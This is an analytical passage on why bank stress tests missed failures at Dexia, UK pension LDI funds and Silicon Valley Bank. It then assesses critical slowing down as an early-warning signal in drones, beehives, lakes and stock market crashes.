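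To show this, they worked out a risk weight from share prices. A bank has no SRISK shortfall if the market value of its shares is at least k × w × total assets, where k is the required capital ratio and

w = 1 / (1 − (1 − k) × LRMES)

With k at 5.5%, a bank whose shares are expected to fall 30% in a crisis (its LRMES) has a market risk weight of 1.4. A bank with an LRMES of 60% has a weight of 2.3, so it needs about 60% more capital for the same assets.

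Acharya and colleagues ranked the banks in the 2011 test by this market weight and by the average regulatory weight under stress. The rank correlation was −0.238, on a scale from 1 (identical orders) to −1 (reversed orders), so the banks that looked safer to regulators tended, weakly, to look riskier to investors. Dexia was in the lowest quarter by regulatory weight and the highest quarter by market weight. The two methods gave more similar results when required capital depended on total assets. The published article adds that banks with the most capital relative to risk-weighted assets did "no better than the rest" in the sovereign debt crisis of 2011.

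Market data in July 2011 would have given a supervisor reason to doubt Dexia's pass, but equally good reason to doubt BNP Paribas, which was in the same two quarters and needed no rescue that year. Any ranking has a quarter of the banks in its top quarter, even in years when none of them fail. The ranking could have justified a closer look at Dexia's funding but could not have shown which bank would collapse by October.

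In December, two months after Dexia's rescue, the authority ran a new exercise, which Acharya and colleagues list as having no scenario. It valued government bonds at market prices, raised the required capital ratio to 9%, and found a shortfall of about €115 billion. Part of the increase came from the higher requirement, but the exercise also counted losses that were already visible in bond prices.

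### UK pension funds in September 2022

The next crisis started in the liability-driven investment (LDI) funds through which many UK pension schemes hold gilts. When long-term interest rates fall, the present value of the pensions a scheme has promised rises, but so does the value of long-dated gilts, so a scheme that owns enough of them is protected. LDI funds borrow to buy gilts, which lets the scheme keep part of its own money in shares and other assets.

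A fund that has borrowed to buy gilts needs cash when yields rise. In a hypothetical example, pension schemes put £100 million into a fund, which borrows another £200 million and buys £300 million of long-dated gilts. The price of these gilts falls by about 20% for each percentage point that yields rise.

1. Yields rise by one point. The gilts are now worth £240 million and the debt is still £200 million, so the schemes' stake has shrunk from £100 million to £40 million.
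2. The fund now has £6 of gilts for every £1 of the schemes' money, up from £3. Its lenders call for more collateral. The manager asks the schemes for £40 million, which would pay off enough debt to bring the ratio back to three.
3. The schemes have to sell other assets to raise the money. In a pooled fund, which serves many small schemes, the manager has to wait for many boards of trustees.
4. If the money does not arrive in time, the manager sells gilts. Restoring the ratio by sales alone means selling £120 million, half of everything the fund still holds.
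5. Other funds are selling similar gilts to the same buyers. Prices fall, yields rise further and the process starts again. If the invented fund has neither raised money nor sold anything, a second rise of one point leaves it with £192 million of gilts and £200 million of debt.

The schemes were suddenly short of cash, but they were not becoming poorer in the usual sense, since higher yields also reduced the present value of the pensions they owed.

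The spiral began after the UK government announced large unfunded tax cuts on Friday 23 September. By Monday, LDI managers were reporting difficulties to the Bank of England. On Tuesday evening several of them warned that their funds would soon owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next morning. Bank staff worked overnight, and on Wednesday 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts. Their yields fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by the time it stopped on 14 October.

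In 2018 the Bank had already examined the calls for collateral that pension funds and other investors would face if interest rates jumped by one percentage point, and it judged that most could meet them. In 2022 the yield on 30-year gilts rose by about 1.3 points between the eve of the announcement and the peak on 28 September. That was only somewhat larger than the rise the Bank had examined, but yields had already climbed by more than two points since the start of the year, which had used up part of the funds' buffers. The sales in step 5 then added to the shock. A test that takes the rise in yields as given and checks only whether each fund can pay omits the effect of those sales.

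Anyone with a trading screen could follow gilt yields in real time, but officials had no regular data on how much each fund had borrowed or how quickly its pension schemes could send it money. With those figures, they might have seen during the summer that the funds' buffers were shrinking.

There were five days between the announcement and the planned winding-up, which is as long as the Financial Policy Committee now allows for delivering collateral. Even a scheme that started on the first afternoon would therefore have had no usable warning. The Bank needed less than a day because it could create the money itself and did not have to wait for trustees. A central bank can do this for government bonds in its own currency, so the episode is a poor model for systems where no institution can step in this way.

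### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had never taken a supervisory stress test when it failed on 10 March 2023. Under the rules in force, SVB's first test would have come in 2024. It would have come in 2020 without the changes that followed a 2018 law, according to Federal Reserve (2023), the central bank's review of its own supervision.

An earlier stress test might not have found SVB's weakness. The main adverse scenarios that the Federal Reserve used in 2022 and 2023 were deep recessions with falling interest rates, but SVB was vulnerable to rising rates. The bank served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021 as investors' money flowed into its clients' accounts. SVB put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when rates rose in 2022. Ninety-four percent of its deposits were uninsured. The Congressional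 Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the view that ordinary supervision, which applies to every bank, was more likely to catch these problems than the special rules for large banks.

The losses hardly showed in SVB's official capital. The bank planned to hold most of its bonds to maturity, so accounting rules let it value them at roughly what it had paid. At the end of 2022 they were worth about $15 billion less than that, while the bank's core capital was $13.7 billion. Its official capital ratio was still 12%, above the 10% average for comparable large banks.

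#### Tests that the bank ran on itself

SVB had its own scenarios. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, the board's limit on interest-rate risk covered only the effect on the next year's income of a gradual one-percentage-point fall in rates. Managers also calculated the economic value of equity, the present value of everything the bank owns minus everything it owes, and estimated how rate changes would affect it. This measure had breached the bank's limits on and off since 2017.

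In April 2022 SVB's managers changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. This improved its economic-value measure, although the bank still held the same bonds. Between March and July they also removed the hedges that protected the bank's income against rising rates. Bloomberg Law reported that SVB had published the economic-value measure for a decade but dropped it from its last annual report, issued 14 days before the collapse.

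From July 2022 SVB also had to test whether it had enough cash to survive a period of heavy withdrawals, and it repeatedly failed. The modelled shortfall was about $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August and about $23 billion over 90 days at the end of September. These results were a clear warning six months before the bank collapsed, but in October managers revised the method in ways that cut the cash needed over 30 days by about $13 billion.

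#### Warnings on file

Supervisors had a good deal of evidence too. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review counts 31 open supervisory findings when SVB failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Some of the signals came from examinations and others from the routine surveillance that the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* chapter describes:

| Date | Signal | What followed |
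|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners report six weaknesses in SVB's management of cash, including unsuitable stress-test assumptions | The rating for liquidity remains satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Examiners issue three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | Supervisors downgrade governance in August |
| June 2022 | A Federal Reserve report lists SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital | No clear effect on the supervision of SVB |
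| August–September 2022 | SVB's own test shows shortfalls of $18 billion and $23 billion | Supervisors accept that the 30-day gap is "operational" |
| November 2022 | Examiners find the bank's interest-rate model unreliable | Supervisors plan a downgrade, but SVB fails first |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve's Board and name SVB as an example | The planned next steps are staff training and outreach to the industry |

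The first entry came 16 months before the failure, and the June 2022 report came nine months before it. Either would have left time to raise capital or sell bonds in an orderly way. But supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action meant to make the bank address its problems. They never delivered it, and the draft is dated 10 March 2023, the day SVB closed.

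According to the review, supervisors kept gathering evidence because they wanted consensus and felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks. They had also recently rated SVB as satisfactory, and its profits were good. Some of this caution is understandable, since similar banks had about ten open findings each and most of those banks did not collapse. Caution about the cash shortfall is harder to defend because, according to the review, the shortfall apparently breached a binding rule.

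Choosing the wrong indicator could also hide the problem. From January 2022 SVB sent the Federal Reserve monthly data on its cash and funding. The review uses these data to calculate the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it would lose in 30 days of stress. Under the full rule, from which SVB was exempt, the ratio fell from 99% in March 2022 to 73% in September, recovered to 97% in November and dropped to 83% in February 2023. Under the looser version due to apply to SVB later in 2023, it stayed between 101% and 104% throughout. An official watching the looser ratio would have seen it hold almost steady above the required 100%, and one who checked the full ratio in November might have concluded the trouble was over.

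Market signals gave little warning of SVB's failure. Its share price fell during 2022 but was fairly stable in the weeks before 8 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. On 1 March only one of 24 analysts recommended selling, and credit ratings had not changed for years. The best market signal came from short sellers, who profit when a share falls and had been increasing their bets since April 2022. On the whole, supervisors' confidential files contained better warnings than the public prices on which measures such as SRISK depend.

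#### The run

On Wednesday 8 March SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took this as a sign of distress. On Thursday they asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, a quarter of all deposits, according to California's financial regulator (DFPI 2023). The regulator's commissioner told the US Senate that the bank ended the day with a cash balance of about minus $958 million (Hewlett 2023). Overnight SVB told supervisors that it expected more than $100 billion of further withdrawals on Friday, and the regulator closed the bank that morning.

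SVB lost more than twice as much in deposits in one day as the $19 billion Washington Mutual lost over 16 days before it failed in 2008. A supervisor used to the older pace would have planned to respond over days but had only hours. SVB could have borrowed from the Federal Reserve against its bonds, but it had pledged little collateral there, had not tested the arrangement in 2022 and could not move its securities quickly. Complying fully with the liquidity rule would have required SVB to hold about $14 billion more in easily sold assets, which would have covered less than three hours of Thursday's withdrawals.

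Minute-by-minute monitoring of deposits would have shown the run clearly on Thursday morning, but it probably would not have saved the bank. The useful signals were those that developed slowly in 2021 and 2022.

### In defence of stress tests

Defenders of stress tests can reply that the tests are meant to set capital and should not be judged as forecasts. In the United States, a large bank normally holds a buffer of 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets above the minimum, and the Federal Reserve resizes it according to the bank's results in the supervisory test. A list of failures like this one leaves out any bank that survives a recession because of a larger buffer, so it makes the tests look worse than they are.

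Frame and colleagues argue that although house prices fell further than in OFHEO's scenario, this does not by itself show that its stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was badly designed. A scenario harsh enough to make failure impossible would require the firms to hold so much capital that the cost might exceed the benefit. They are much more critical of the assumption that house prices would rise for the first ten quarters, since new mortgages are most likely to default in their early years.

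The defence is valid when the scenario was unlucky, but it does not excuse a default model that nobody updated or a risk weight that treated a government bond as riskless. The tests were meant to set capital requirements, and these errors made the requirements wrong.

These comparisons also hold market and supervisory signals to a lower standard than stress tests, because researchers know which banks failed and can look back for a warning. The same signal can appear at a bank that survives, as it did at BNP Paribas. The Federal Reserve's review does not report what happened to the other banks on its June 2022 list, so readers cannot calculate how often a listed bank went on to fail. Without that figure, the claim that live monitoring catches what stress tests miss rests only on cases where a warning preceded a failure.

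The Federal Reserve suggests that supervisors add reverse stress tests, which start from a bank's failure and work back to what could cause it, so supervisors don't have to guess the size of the next shock. For the invented LDI fund, the test would show that a rise in yields of a little under two points wipes out the schemes' stake. For SVB, supervisors would have asked how much money could leave in a day before the bank ran out of cash. They could then monitor the distance to that breaking point, which shrinks as yields climb or uninsured deposits grow, and require more capital or cash while there is still time to raise it.

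## Critical slowing down as a warning signal, from theory to drone flights

A supervisor has to know where a breaking point is to monitor the distance to it. Critical slowing down might give a warning without that knowledge. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which would explain the changes in ordinary fluctuations that Battiston and colleagues described. By measuring such changes, an engineer could look for trouble in a running machine without a scenario or even a model of how the machine works.

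The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues made the general case for these warning signs in a 2009 review. Psych Safety's *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, a summary of that review, describes the signs as generic, meaning that they do not depend on what a system is made of and so should look alike in lakes, the climate, markets and animal populations. Researchers have since looked for them in market prices, power grids, drones and beehives. The drone results are encouraging, but those from hives and lakes are mostly poor.

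### A ball in a flattening bowl

If a ball at the bottom of a bowl of thick syrup is nudged, it rolls back to the centre without overshooting. In a deep bowl, the steep sides bring it back quickly. If the bowl slowly becomes shallower, the ball still rests in the same place but takes longer to return. The next nudge often arrives before the ball has recovered from the last one, so it wanders further from the centre. At the tipping point, the bowl is flat and the ball no longer rolls back.

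The ball's average position does not change until the end, but its slower return and wider wandering appear earlier. An observer can measure both without knowing the shape of the bowl.

### The formulas

Let x be the ball's distance from rest and λ the rate at which it returns. If nothing disturbs the ball, a displacement shrinks by the factor e^(−λt) after a time t. The recovery time is 1/λ, after which 37% of the displacement is left. With random nudges of strength σ, the motion follows the equation

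dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where dW is a fresh random nudge at each instant, unrelated to earlier ones.

Suppose that an instrument records x at intervals of Δt. A fraction e^(−λΔt) of each reading survives into the next, and the rest of the next reading is new noise. This fraction is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it:

lag-1 autocorrelation = e^(−λΔt)

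The variance is the average squared distance from rest. Noise adds σ² to it every second, while the pull towards the centre removes 2λ times its current value. The two effects balance when

variance = σ²/2λ

If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per second and the instrument takes one reading a second, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold:

| Return rate λ (per second) | Recovery time | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance compared with first row |
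|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 seconds | 0.61 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 seconds | 0.82 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 20 seconds | 0.95 | 20 |

Autocorrelation rises mostly at the start, because near the tipping point it is already close to its maximum of 1. The variance keeps doubling each time λ halves, but it also depends on σ. If the nudges become stronger, the variance rises even in a healthy system, while the autocorrelation stays the same.

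The interval between readings also matters. With 100 readings a second, the same tenfold fall in λ would raise the autocorrelation only from 0.990 to 0.999, which is easy to miss.

### How much data a warning needs

An observer has to estimate λ from limited data, and each recovery from a disturbance adds only a little information. Even with a perfect, continuous record, the estimate is typically off by a fraction of about √(2/n), where n is the number of recovery times in the record. The error is about 45% with 10 recovery times, 20% with 50 and 10% with 200. An observer therefore needs roughly 50 recovery times of data before λ halves and another 50 afterwards to notice the change.

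Taking readings more often does not solve this problem. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer, 2021) gives the example of a person standing still. The body corrects its balance about three times a second, so a 30-second recording covers about 90 corrections. That is enough to judge how stable the person is, and taking 1,000 readings a second adds nothing useful.

The indicators become harder to estimate when λ is changing. Observers usually calculate them over a sliding window, such as the latest 50 seconds. If the window is too short, the estimate is mostly noise. If it is too long, it mixes new data with data from when the system was healthier, which hides the change. The problem gets worse as the tipping point approaches. A 50-second window holds 50 recovery times when λ is 1 per second, but only five when λ has fallen to 0.1. An observer can get a clear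 warning only if the system drifts slowly compared with how fast it recovers.

Van der Bolt and colleagues measured this effect in simulations. In their main model, people harvest a natural resource more and more heavily until it collapses. They varied how quickly the resource responds, ran the model 100 times at each speed, and looked for rising autocorrelation and variability in the 2,500 readings before each collapse. They found a statistically significant rise in around 40% of the runs with the slowest system they plotted, and in around 90% with the fastest. When they kept the system the same but made the harvest grow eight times as fast, the share of runs with a significant rise fell from 100% to between 60% and 68%, partly because a quicker collapse left fewer readings.

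It follows that a fast system supplies the necessary data sooner. Unfortunately, human response time does not shrink with it. Take an invented system that reaches its tipping point after 1,000 of its original recovery times, and an alarm that sounds after 600. The operator needs one minute to respond:

| Recovery time at the start | Time to the tipping point | Lead time | Usable warning |
|---|---|---|---|
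| 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds | 4 seconds | −56 seconds |
| 1 second | 16 minutes 40 seconds | 6 minutes 40 seconds | 5 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 day | 1,000 days | 400 days | Almost 400 days |

The indicator works equally well in all three rows, but in the first row only a machine could use it. In the last row, the observer needs well over a year of steady records before the alarm is meaningful. Van der Bolt and colleagues see one advantage in slow systems, which may take so long to collapse that people can still reverse the change after the tipping point. They add that societies are also slow to act, especially when the evidence is weak and the danger is not yet obvious.

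### Drones with damaged propellers

The most thorough test on a machine comes from the Netherlands. For *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) damaged the propellers of a small four-rotor drone and looked for critical slowing down in its rotor speeds.

The drone's controller measures its motion and corrects the rotors up to 1,000 times a second. A damaged blade produces less thrust and more vibration. The vibration disturbs the sensors, so the controller corrects for movements that are not real, which can make the vibration worse. Until that happens, the controller compensates so well that the damage hardly shows. With 10% blade damage, the drone followed almost the same path as when intact. At about 30%, it consistently lost control and shot upwards with its rotor speeds swinging wildly. In demanding conditions, this sometimes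 happened at 15%.

The researchers analysed 247 flights of about a minute each: 50 with no damage, 105 with 10% damage and 92 with 15%. They damaged one propeller at a time. The drone hovered, flew in circles or moved between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. For each rotor they took 500 speed readings a second and subtracted a short moving average to remove slow trends. They calculated the autocorrelation over a sliding window of 300 readings, or 0.6 seconds. They chose this window because it put the values without damage near 0.5, which left room for a rise.

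They compared the median autocorrelation of each rotor on each flight using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen value from the damaged flights is higher than one from the healthy flights. A 0.5 means that the indicator does not distinguish damaged from healthy flights, and a 1 means that it always does. The probability was 0.59 at 10% damage (95% confidence interval 0.54–0.63) and 0.76 at 15% damage (0.72–0.80).

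The effect is real but modest. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), the study's preprint, reports a typical rise in autocorrelation of 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%. The first rise is about a quarter of the spread of the middle half of healthy values, and the second is slightly larger than that spread. If healthy and damaged values follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm that sounds for 5% of healthy values would catch about a quarter of values at 15% damage and fewer than a tenth at 10%.

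An alarm on a real drone might perform better than this rough calculation suggests. Most of the rise occurred in the damaged rotor, but the researchers pooled all four because an operator would not know which one was damaged. They also pooled different manoeuvres and excluded flights that ended in a crash, which left out some of the least stable ones. However, they treated the four rotors on a flight as independent, although one controller drives them all, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

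The results also depended on which propeller was damaged. With a 15% cut, the probability of superiority was 0.83 for the rear propellers and 0.70 for the front ones. The researchers think this is because the battery sits towards the back, so the rear motors have to work harder. A 10% cut at the front gave only 0.54, which could have been chance. The difference between front and rear is useful evidence for the method, since a designer who assumed the drone was symmetrical would have missed it.

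In another 120 flights, a person piloted a similar drone with different control software, which relies less on the sensors that vibration disturbs. This drone could hover with 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose as the damage increased.

Van Beers and colleagues state that the indicator does not show how far away the threshold is or what is causing the instability. It also needs a healthy baseline for comparison, so a drone that was already close to instability when new might fail before the indicator had risen noticeably. They compare the signal to pain in an ankle, which is a reason to be careful but does not show what is wrong.

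The researchers calculated the indicator after the flights, and the damage stayed the same throughout each flight, so the experiment did not measure a lead time. The results best support using the indicator for checks between flights. An operator who saw it rise could ground the drone for inspection, and taking an hour to decide would hardly matter.

### Warnings less than a second before a crash

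A follow-up study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), did measure lead time, using recordings of 91 real losses of control on four drones. In 83 of them, the drone spun rapidly on the spot until it began to wobble and tipped over. The other eight were sudden uncontrolled climbs. For the spinning drones, the researchers defined the moment of loss of control as when the drone tilted past 90 degrees.

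Their method compares recent autocorrelation values with two reference sets, one for healthy flight and one for failure, over three periods of different lengths, such as 0.3, 1 and 1.5 seconds. As the drone becomes unstable, the shortest period triggers an alarm first because it contains the fewest old, healthy values. The method uses the delay between the first and second alarms to estimate when the third will come, which should be when the drone loses control.

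The method does not need data from crashes. When the researchers replaced the failure set with assumed values between 0.9 and 1, where the theory places the tipping point, it detected just as many failures on the drone they tested, though slightly later.

| Drone | Losses of control detected | False alarms on healthy flights |
|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 |
| CineGo | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 |
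| SuperKnight5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| DamselFly | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 |

The detection rate is excellent, but five of the 31 healthy flights (about one in six) also set off an alarm. Some of the healthy flights included violent manoeuvres, which makes them a hard test, and the alarm on the SuperKnight5 came during rotor oscillations that the researchers considered worrying in themselves. Even so, a drone making ten such flights a day would average more than one false alarm daily.

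The longest warning was 0.9 seconds, and the average on the DataCan75 was about 0.44 seconds. A pilot could do very little in that time, but the drone's controller runs 4,000 times a second, so in 0.44 seconds it would have about 1,760 chances to correct the motion. The researchers consider this enough to prevent the loss of control, but they did not test a recovery. On two drones for which they had not tuned the method, it detected all eight uncontrolled climbs but predicted their timing less reliably, with average errors of about three seconds on one drone and 0.7 seconds on the other.

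Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, simulated a simpler problem, a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. They multiplied the force that topples the pole by different factors and ran 100 simulations at each setting. When the factor rose from 1 to 2, the median autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79, which was an early warning because the pole stayed almost as close to vertical as before. At a factor of 2.5, the autocorrelation was 0.83 and the pole was visibly less steady. At 3, the pole fell in 98 of the 100 runs.

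Their flights with a real drone were less reassuring. When they cut one propeller so that it lost about 14.5% of its thrust, the autocorrelation rose during figure-of-eight flights but did not change noticeably while the drone hovered. With a loss of 21.5%, it rose clearly even in hovering flight. Of the five figure-of-eight flights with that damage, three ended in a crash and two included uncontrolled climbs. A quick hover at the start of a flight would have detected the 21.5% loss here, but not the 14.5% loss. The indicator reflects stability under present conditions, so a system that currently appears stable may still fail under strain.

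### Ten beehives in northern Italy

The drone researchers knew what was pushing their machines towards failure and could repeat the flights, advantages that beekeepers lack. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether the signal could predict the collapse of honey bee colonies.

They began with models of a colony in which more and more foraging bees die. The models have a tipping point, and theory predicts slowing down before it. But when the researchers simulated a year of data, they found no lasting, statistically significant rise in autocorrelation or variance, however often they sampled. A reliable trend appeared only with about 1,600 days of data, far longer than a beekeeper can wait. Even this figure is optimistic, because they simulated ten death rates separately, each for that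 long.

The formula for the error shows why a year is too short. The reported return rate fell from 0.078 to 0.056 per day, a drop of 28%. At those rates, a year contains fewer than 30 recovery times, so the error in the estimate is close to 30%, about as large as the drop.

The real data came from ten hives that another team had monitored in 2018. Beekeepers treated five of them against a parasitic mite and left the other five infested. All the treated colonies survived, and four of the infested ones collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November.

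Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by the area under the ROC curve, which for a simple comparison of two groups is the same quantity as the probability of superiority in the drone study. This makes a rough comparison possible:

| Test | Indicator | Score (0.5 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, 10% damage | Rising autocorrelation | 0.59 |
| Drone, 15% damage | Rising autocorrelation | 0.76 |
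| Hives, daily averages | Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 |
| Hives, daily averages | Rising variance | 0.32 |
| Hives, daily averages | Falling mean temperature | 0.57 |
| Hives, 20-minute readings | Rising autocorrelation | 0.38 |
| Hives, 20-minute readings | Rising variance | 0.53 |
| Hives, 20-minute readings | Falling mean temperature | 0.66 |

Autocorrelation and variance often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in hives that survived. Average temperature scored slightly better than either. Ten hives are too few for precise scores, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.66 means little. Still, if slowing down were a strong signal of collapse, it should have scored clearly above chance.

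Falling mean temperature, the best indicator, would have made a poor alarm. Even with a threshold chosen in hindsight, it set off an alarm in all five treated hives, none of which collapsed. With daily data, it also missed two infested hives that did collapse. Some alarms came several weeks before a sharp change in the hive's temperature, but the researchers could not calculate a lead time because nobody recorded exactly when each colony died. They suggest that an unreliable alert could still be worthwhile if it came a month early and led to preventive action. That depends on the cost of the action, which is far lower for inspecting a healthy hive than for halting a market.

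### Lakes, in experiments and in ordinary records

Warning signals should be easier to detect in lakes. A shallow lake can tip from clear to murky when too many nutrients wash into it, which ecologists regard as a textbook case of a tipping point. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached the shift. Sediment from another lake shows that it flickered between clear and murky for years before it finally changed.

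The signal is much weaker in ordinary monitoring data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined long plankton records from nine lakes around the world, treating the microscopic plants and tiny animals in each lake as separate cases. Many of the 18 cases had changed abruptly, but only four met their criteria for a critical transition, the kind of shift that slowing down should precede.

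O'Brien and colleagues then tested the indicators on 44 data series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. They chose the method of removing trends and seasonal patterns that gave the most correct predictions in the lakes that changed, so the test favoured the indicators. Most still did no better than chance. Indicators that combined several kinds of plankton were slightly better than those based on one, and a recent machine-learning model performed poorly. They concluded that ecologists should look for ways to predict a loss of resilience that do not depend on critical transitions.

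The Wisconsin result is consistent with this, because Carpenter and colleagues pushed their lake steadily in a known direction, which is close to what the theory assumes. In an ordinary lake, weather, pollution and fishing all change at once, and nobody knows beforehand whether the lake is approaching a tipping point.

### Choosing what to measure

Part of the difference between the drones and the bees may come from what the researchers measured. A controller keeps some quantity steady, so trouble shows up later in that quantity than in the effort needed to control it. The drone researchers measured rotor speeds, which reflect the controller's effort. The hive sensors measured temperature, which the bees keep near 35°C in summer. In several hives, the number of bees fell for weeks while the temperature stayed steady. Data on how hard the bees were working to heat the hive might have given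 an earlier signal, though nobody has shown this.

When a system has many interacting parts, people monitoring it must also choose which parts to watch. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators that suddenly start to move in step once the links between them are strong enough. This effect emerges from the interactions between oscillators, and no single oscillator causes it. They found that, by two of their measures, monitoring just three to five well-chosen oscillators could give almost as good a warning as monitoring all of them.

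How closely the few monitored oscillators moved together gave a much stronger warning than how much that closeness fluctuated. The researchers picked the best oscillators by first observing the whole network at 90% of the critical link strength, but in practice an operator would not know where the 90% mark was. The results also come from simulations of a standard model, in which only one thing changes at a time.

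### Failures that give no signal

Critical slowing down can warn of a failure only if the system's ability to recover weakens first. If somebody kicks a ball out of a deep bowl, the ball's earlier movements give no sign of the kick. Van Beers and colleagues therefore exclude collisions and sudden breakages from their forecasts. Similarly, the Bank for International Settlements' forecasting model did not predict the shock of the Covid-19 pandemic.

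A system can also fail by chance, because a run of random nudges in the same direction may carry the ball over the rim even though the bowl has not changed. The risk is highest when the noise is strong and the rim is low. Strong noise can also shorten the warning when a system really is approaching a tipping point. In some of van der Bolt and colleagues' simulations, noisier systems collapsed earlier, when they were further from the tipping point and their recovery had slowed less.

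Other failures develop too fast for the measurement to detect. If the bowl flattens in ten seconds and the observer uses a 60-second window, then when the ball escapes, at least five-sixths of the data still come from the healthy period. A shorter window would help only if it contained enough recoveries. Proverbio and colleagues suspect that this happens to bees, since food shortages, bad weather or a worsening infestation can raise the death rate quickly.

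Some abrupt changes involve no tipping point. If a factory suddenly doubles the pollution it releases into a lake, the lake may change just as suddenly, simply because its conditions changed. O'Brien and colleagues' classification includes these stepwise changes, and there is no reason to expect slowing down before them.

### Signals that no failure follows

The indicators can also rise for harmless reasons. Variance goes up whenever the disturbances get stronger, for example when a drone flies into gusty wind. Autocorrelation goes up when the disturbances change more slowly, for example when steady spells of weather replace quick showers. The noise in the hive temperatures was slow-changing, and it did not follow the bell curve that the simplest theory assumes.

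Even a change in data processing can look like slowing down. Suppose successive readings are unrelated, so the autocorrelation is zero. If the data supplier starts publishing the average of the latest two readings, each published figure shares one reading with the figure before it. The autocorrelation then rises to 0.5, although the system has not changed.

The slowdown may also be real but stop before it becomes dangerous. If λ falls from 1 to 0.5 per second and stays there, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.61 and the system keeps working. The indicators show that recovery has slowed, but not whether it will continue to slow.

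Checking whether variance and autocorrelation rise together can rule out some of these explanations, since stronger noise alone raises only the variance. But as with the banking indicators, measuring the false-alarm rate requires tests on systems that did not fail, and the drone forecasts, which have the best detection rate, were tested on only 31 healthy flights.

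## Whether market crashes show critical slowing down

Daily stock price records go back more than a century and cover both crashes and long calm periods, so they allow a larger test of critical slowing down than 31 healthy drone flights. Most researchers who have looked for signs of it in these records found no consistent rise in autocorrelation before crashes. Some found rising variance, but variance also rose in years when no crash followed.

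### Measuring slowing down in prices

Researchers usually start from the logarithm of a price, so that equal percentage changes count equally. Daily returns (the percentage changes) are unsuitable because their autocorrelation is normally close to zero. Researchers then fit a smooth trend to the log prices, usually with a Gaussian filter, a moving average that gives the nearest days the most weight. They subtract this trend and calculate the autocorrelation and variance of the remainder over a sliding window.

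They use Kendall's tau to test whether an indicator is rising. Tau is the number of pairs of readings in which the later one is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Readings of 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 and 0.80 form six pairs, five rising and one falling, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1, when every reading is lower than the one before, to 1, when every reading is higher.

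The ordinary significance test for tau treats the readings as independent. But two successive 100-day windows share 99 days, so the indicator drifts slowly, and even a random drift can look like a strong trend.

### Four crises and one signal

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, used a 100-day window to examine the 200 trading days before each of four crises, and then a 250-day window to examine the 500 days before each. Their filter was ten days wide. To allow for the overlap between windows, they built 1,000 artificial price histories from randomly drawn daily returns and counted how many showed at least as strong a rise as the real data.

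For the 2008 crisis they used three series: the S&P 500, the VIX (an index of expected swings in the S&P 500) and the TED spread, which is the gap between a three-month interbank interest rate and the rate on US Treasury bills. The results for autocorrelation were:

| Crisis | Series | Tau, 200 days | Chance of as strong a rise | Tau, 500 days | Chance of as strong a rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
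| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 | 0.78 | 4.5% | −0.57 | 84% |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng | −0.29 | 67% | 0.39 | 25% |
| Dot-com crash, 2000 | Nasdaq | −0.67 | 90% | −0.56 | 83% |
| 2008 crisis | S&P 500 | −0.64 | 87% | −0.56 | 83% |
| 2008 crisis | TED spread | 0.49 | 19% | −0.38 | 70% |
| 2008 crisis | VIX | −0.60 | 87% | −0.51 | 83% |

Autocorrelation rose significantly only before Black Monday, and only in the shorter stretch of data. Diks and colleagues found a rise with many window and filter settings for that case. But twelve independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 5% by chance about 46% of the time, so one significant result in twelve is weak evidence. Their data ended on 13 October 1987, six days before the crash, which is too little time for a supervisor to make firms raise capital. They did not test whether the rise was already significant earlier.

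The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, did not rise significantly before any of the crises. The rise came closest to significance before the 2008 crisis in the S&P 500 (5.2%) and before the dot-com crash in the Nasdaq (6.2%).

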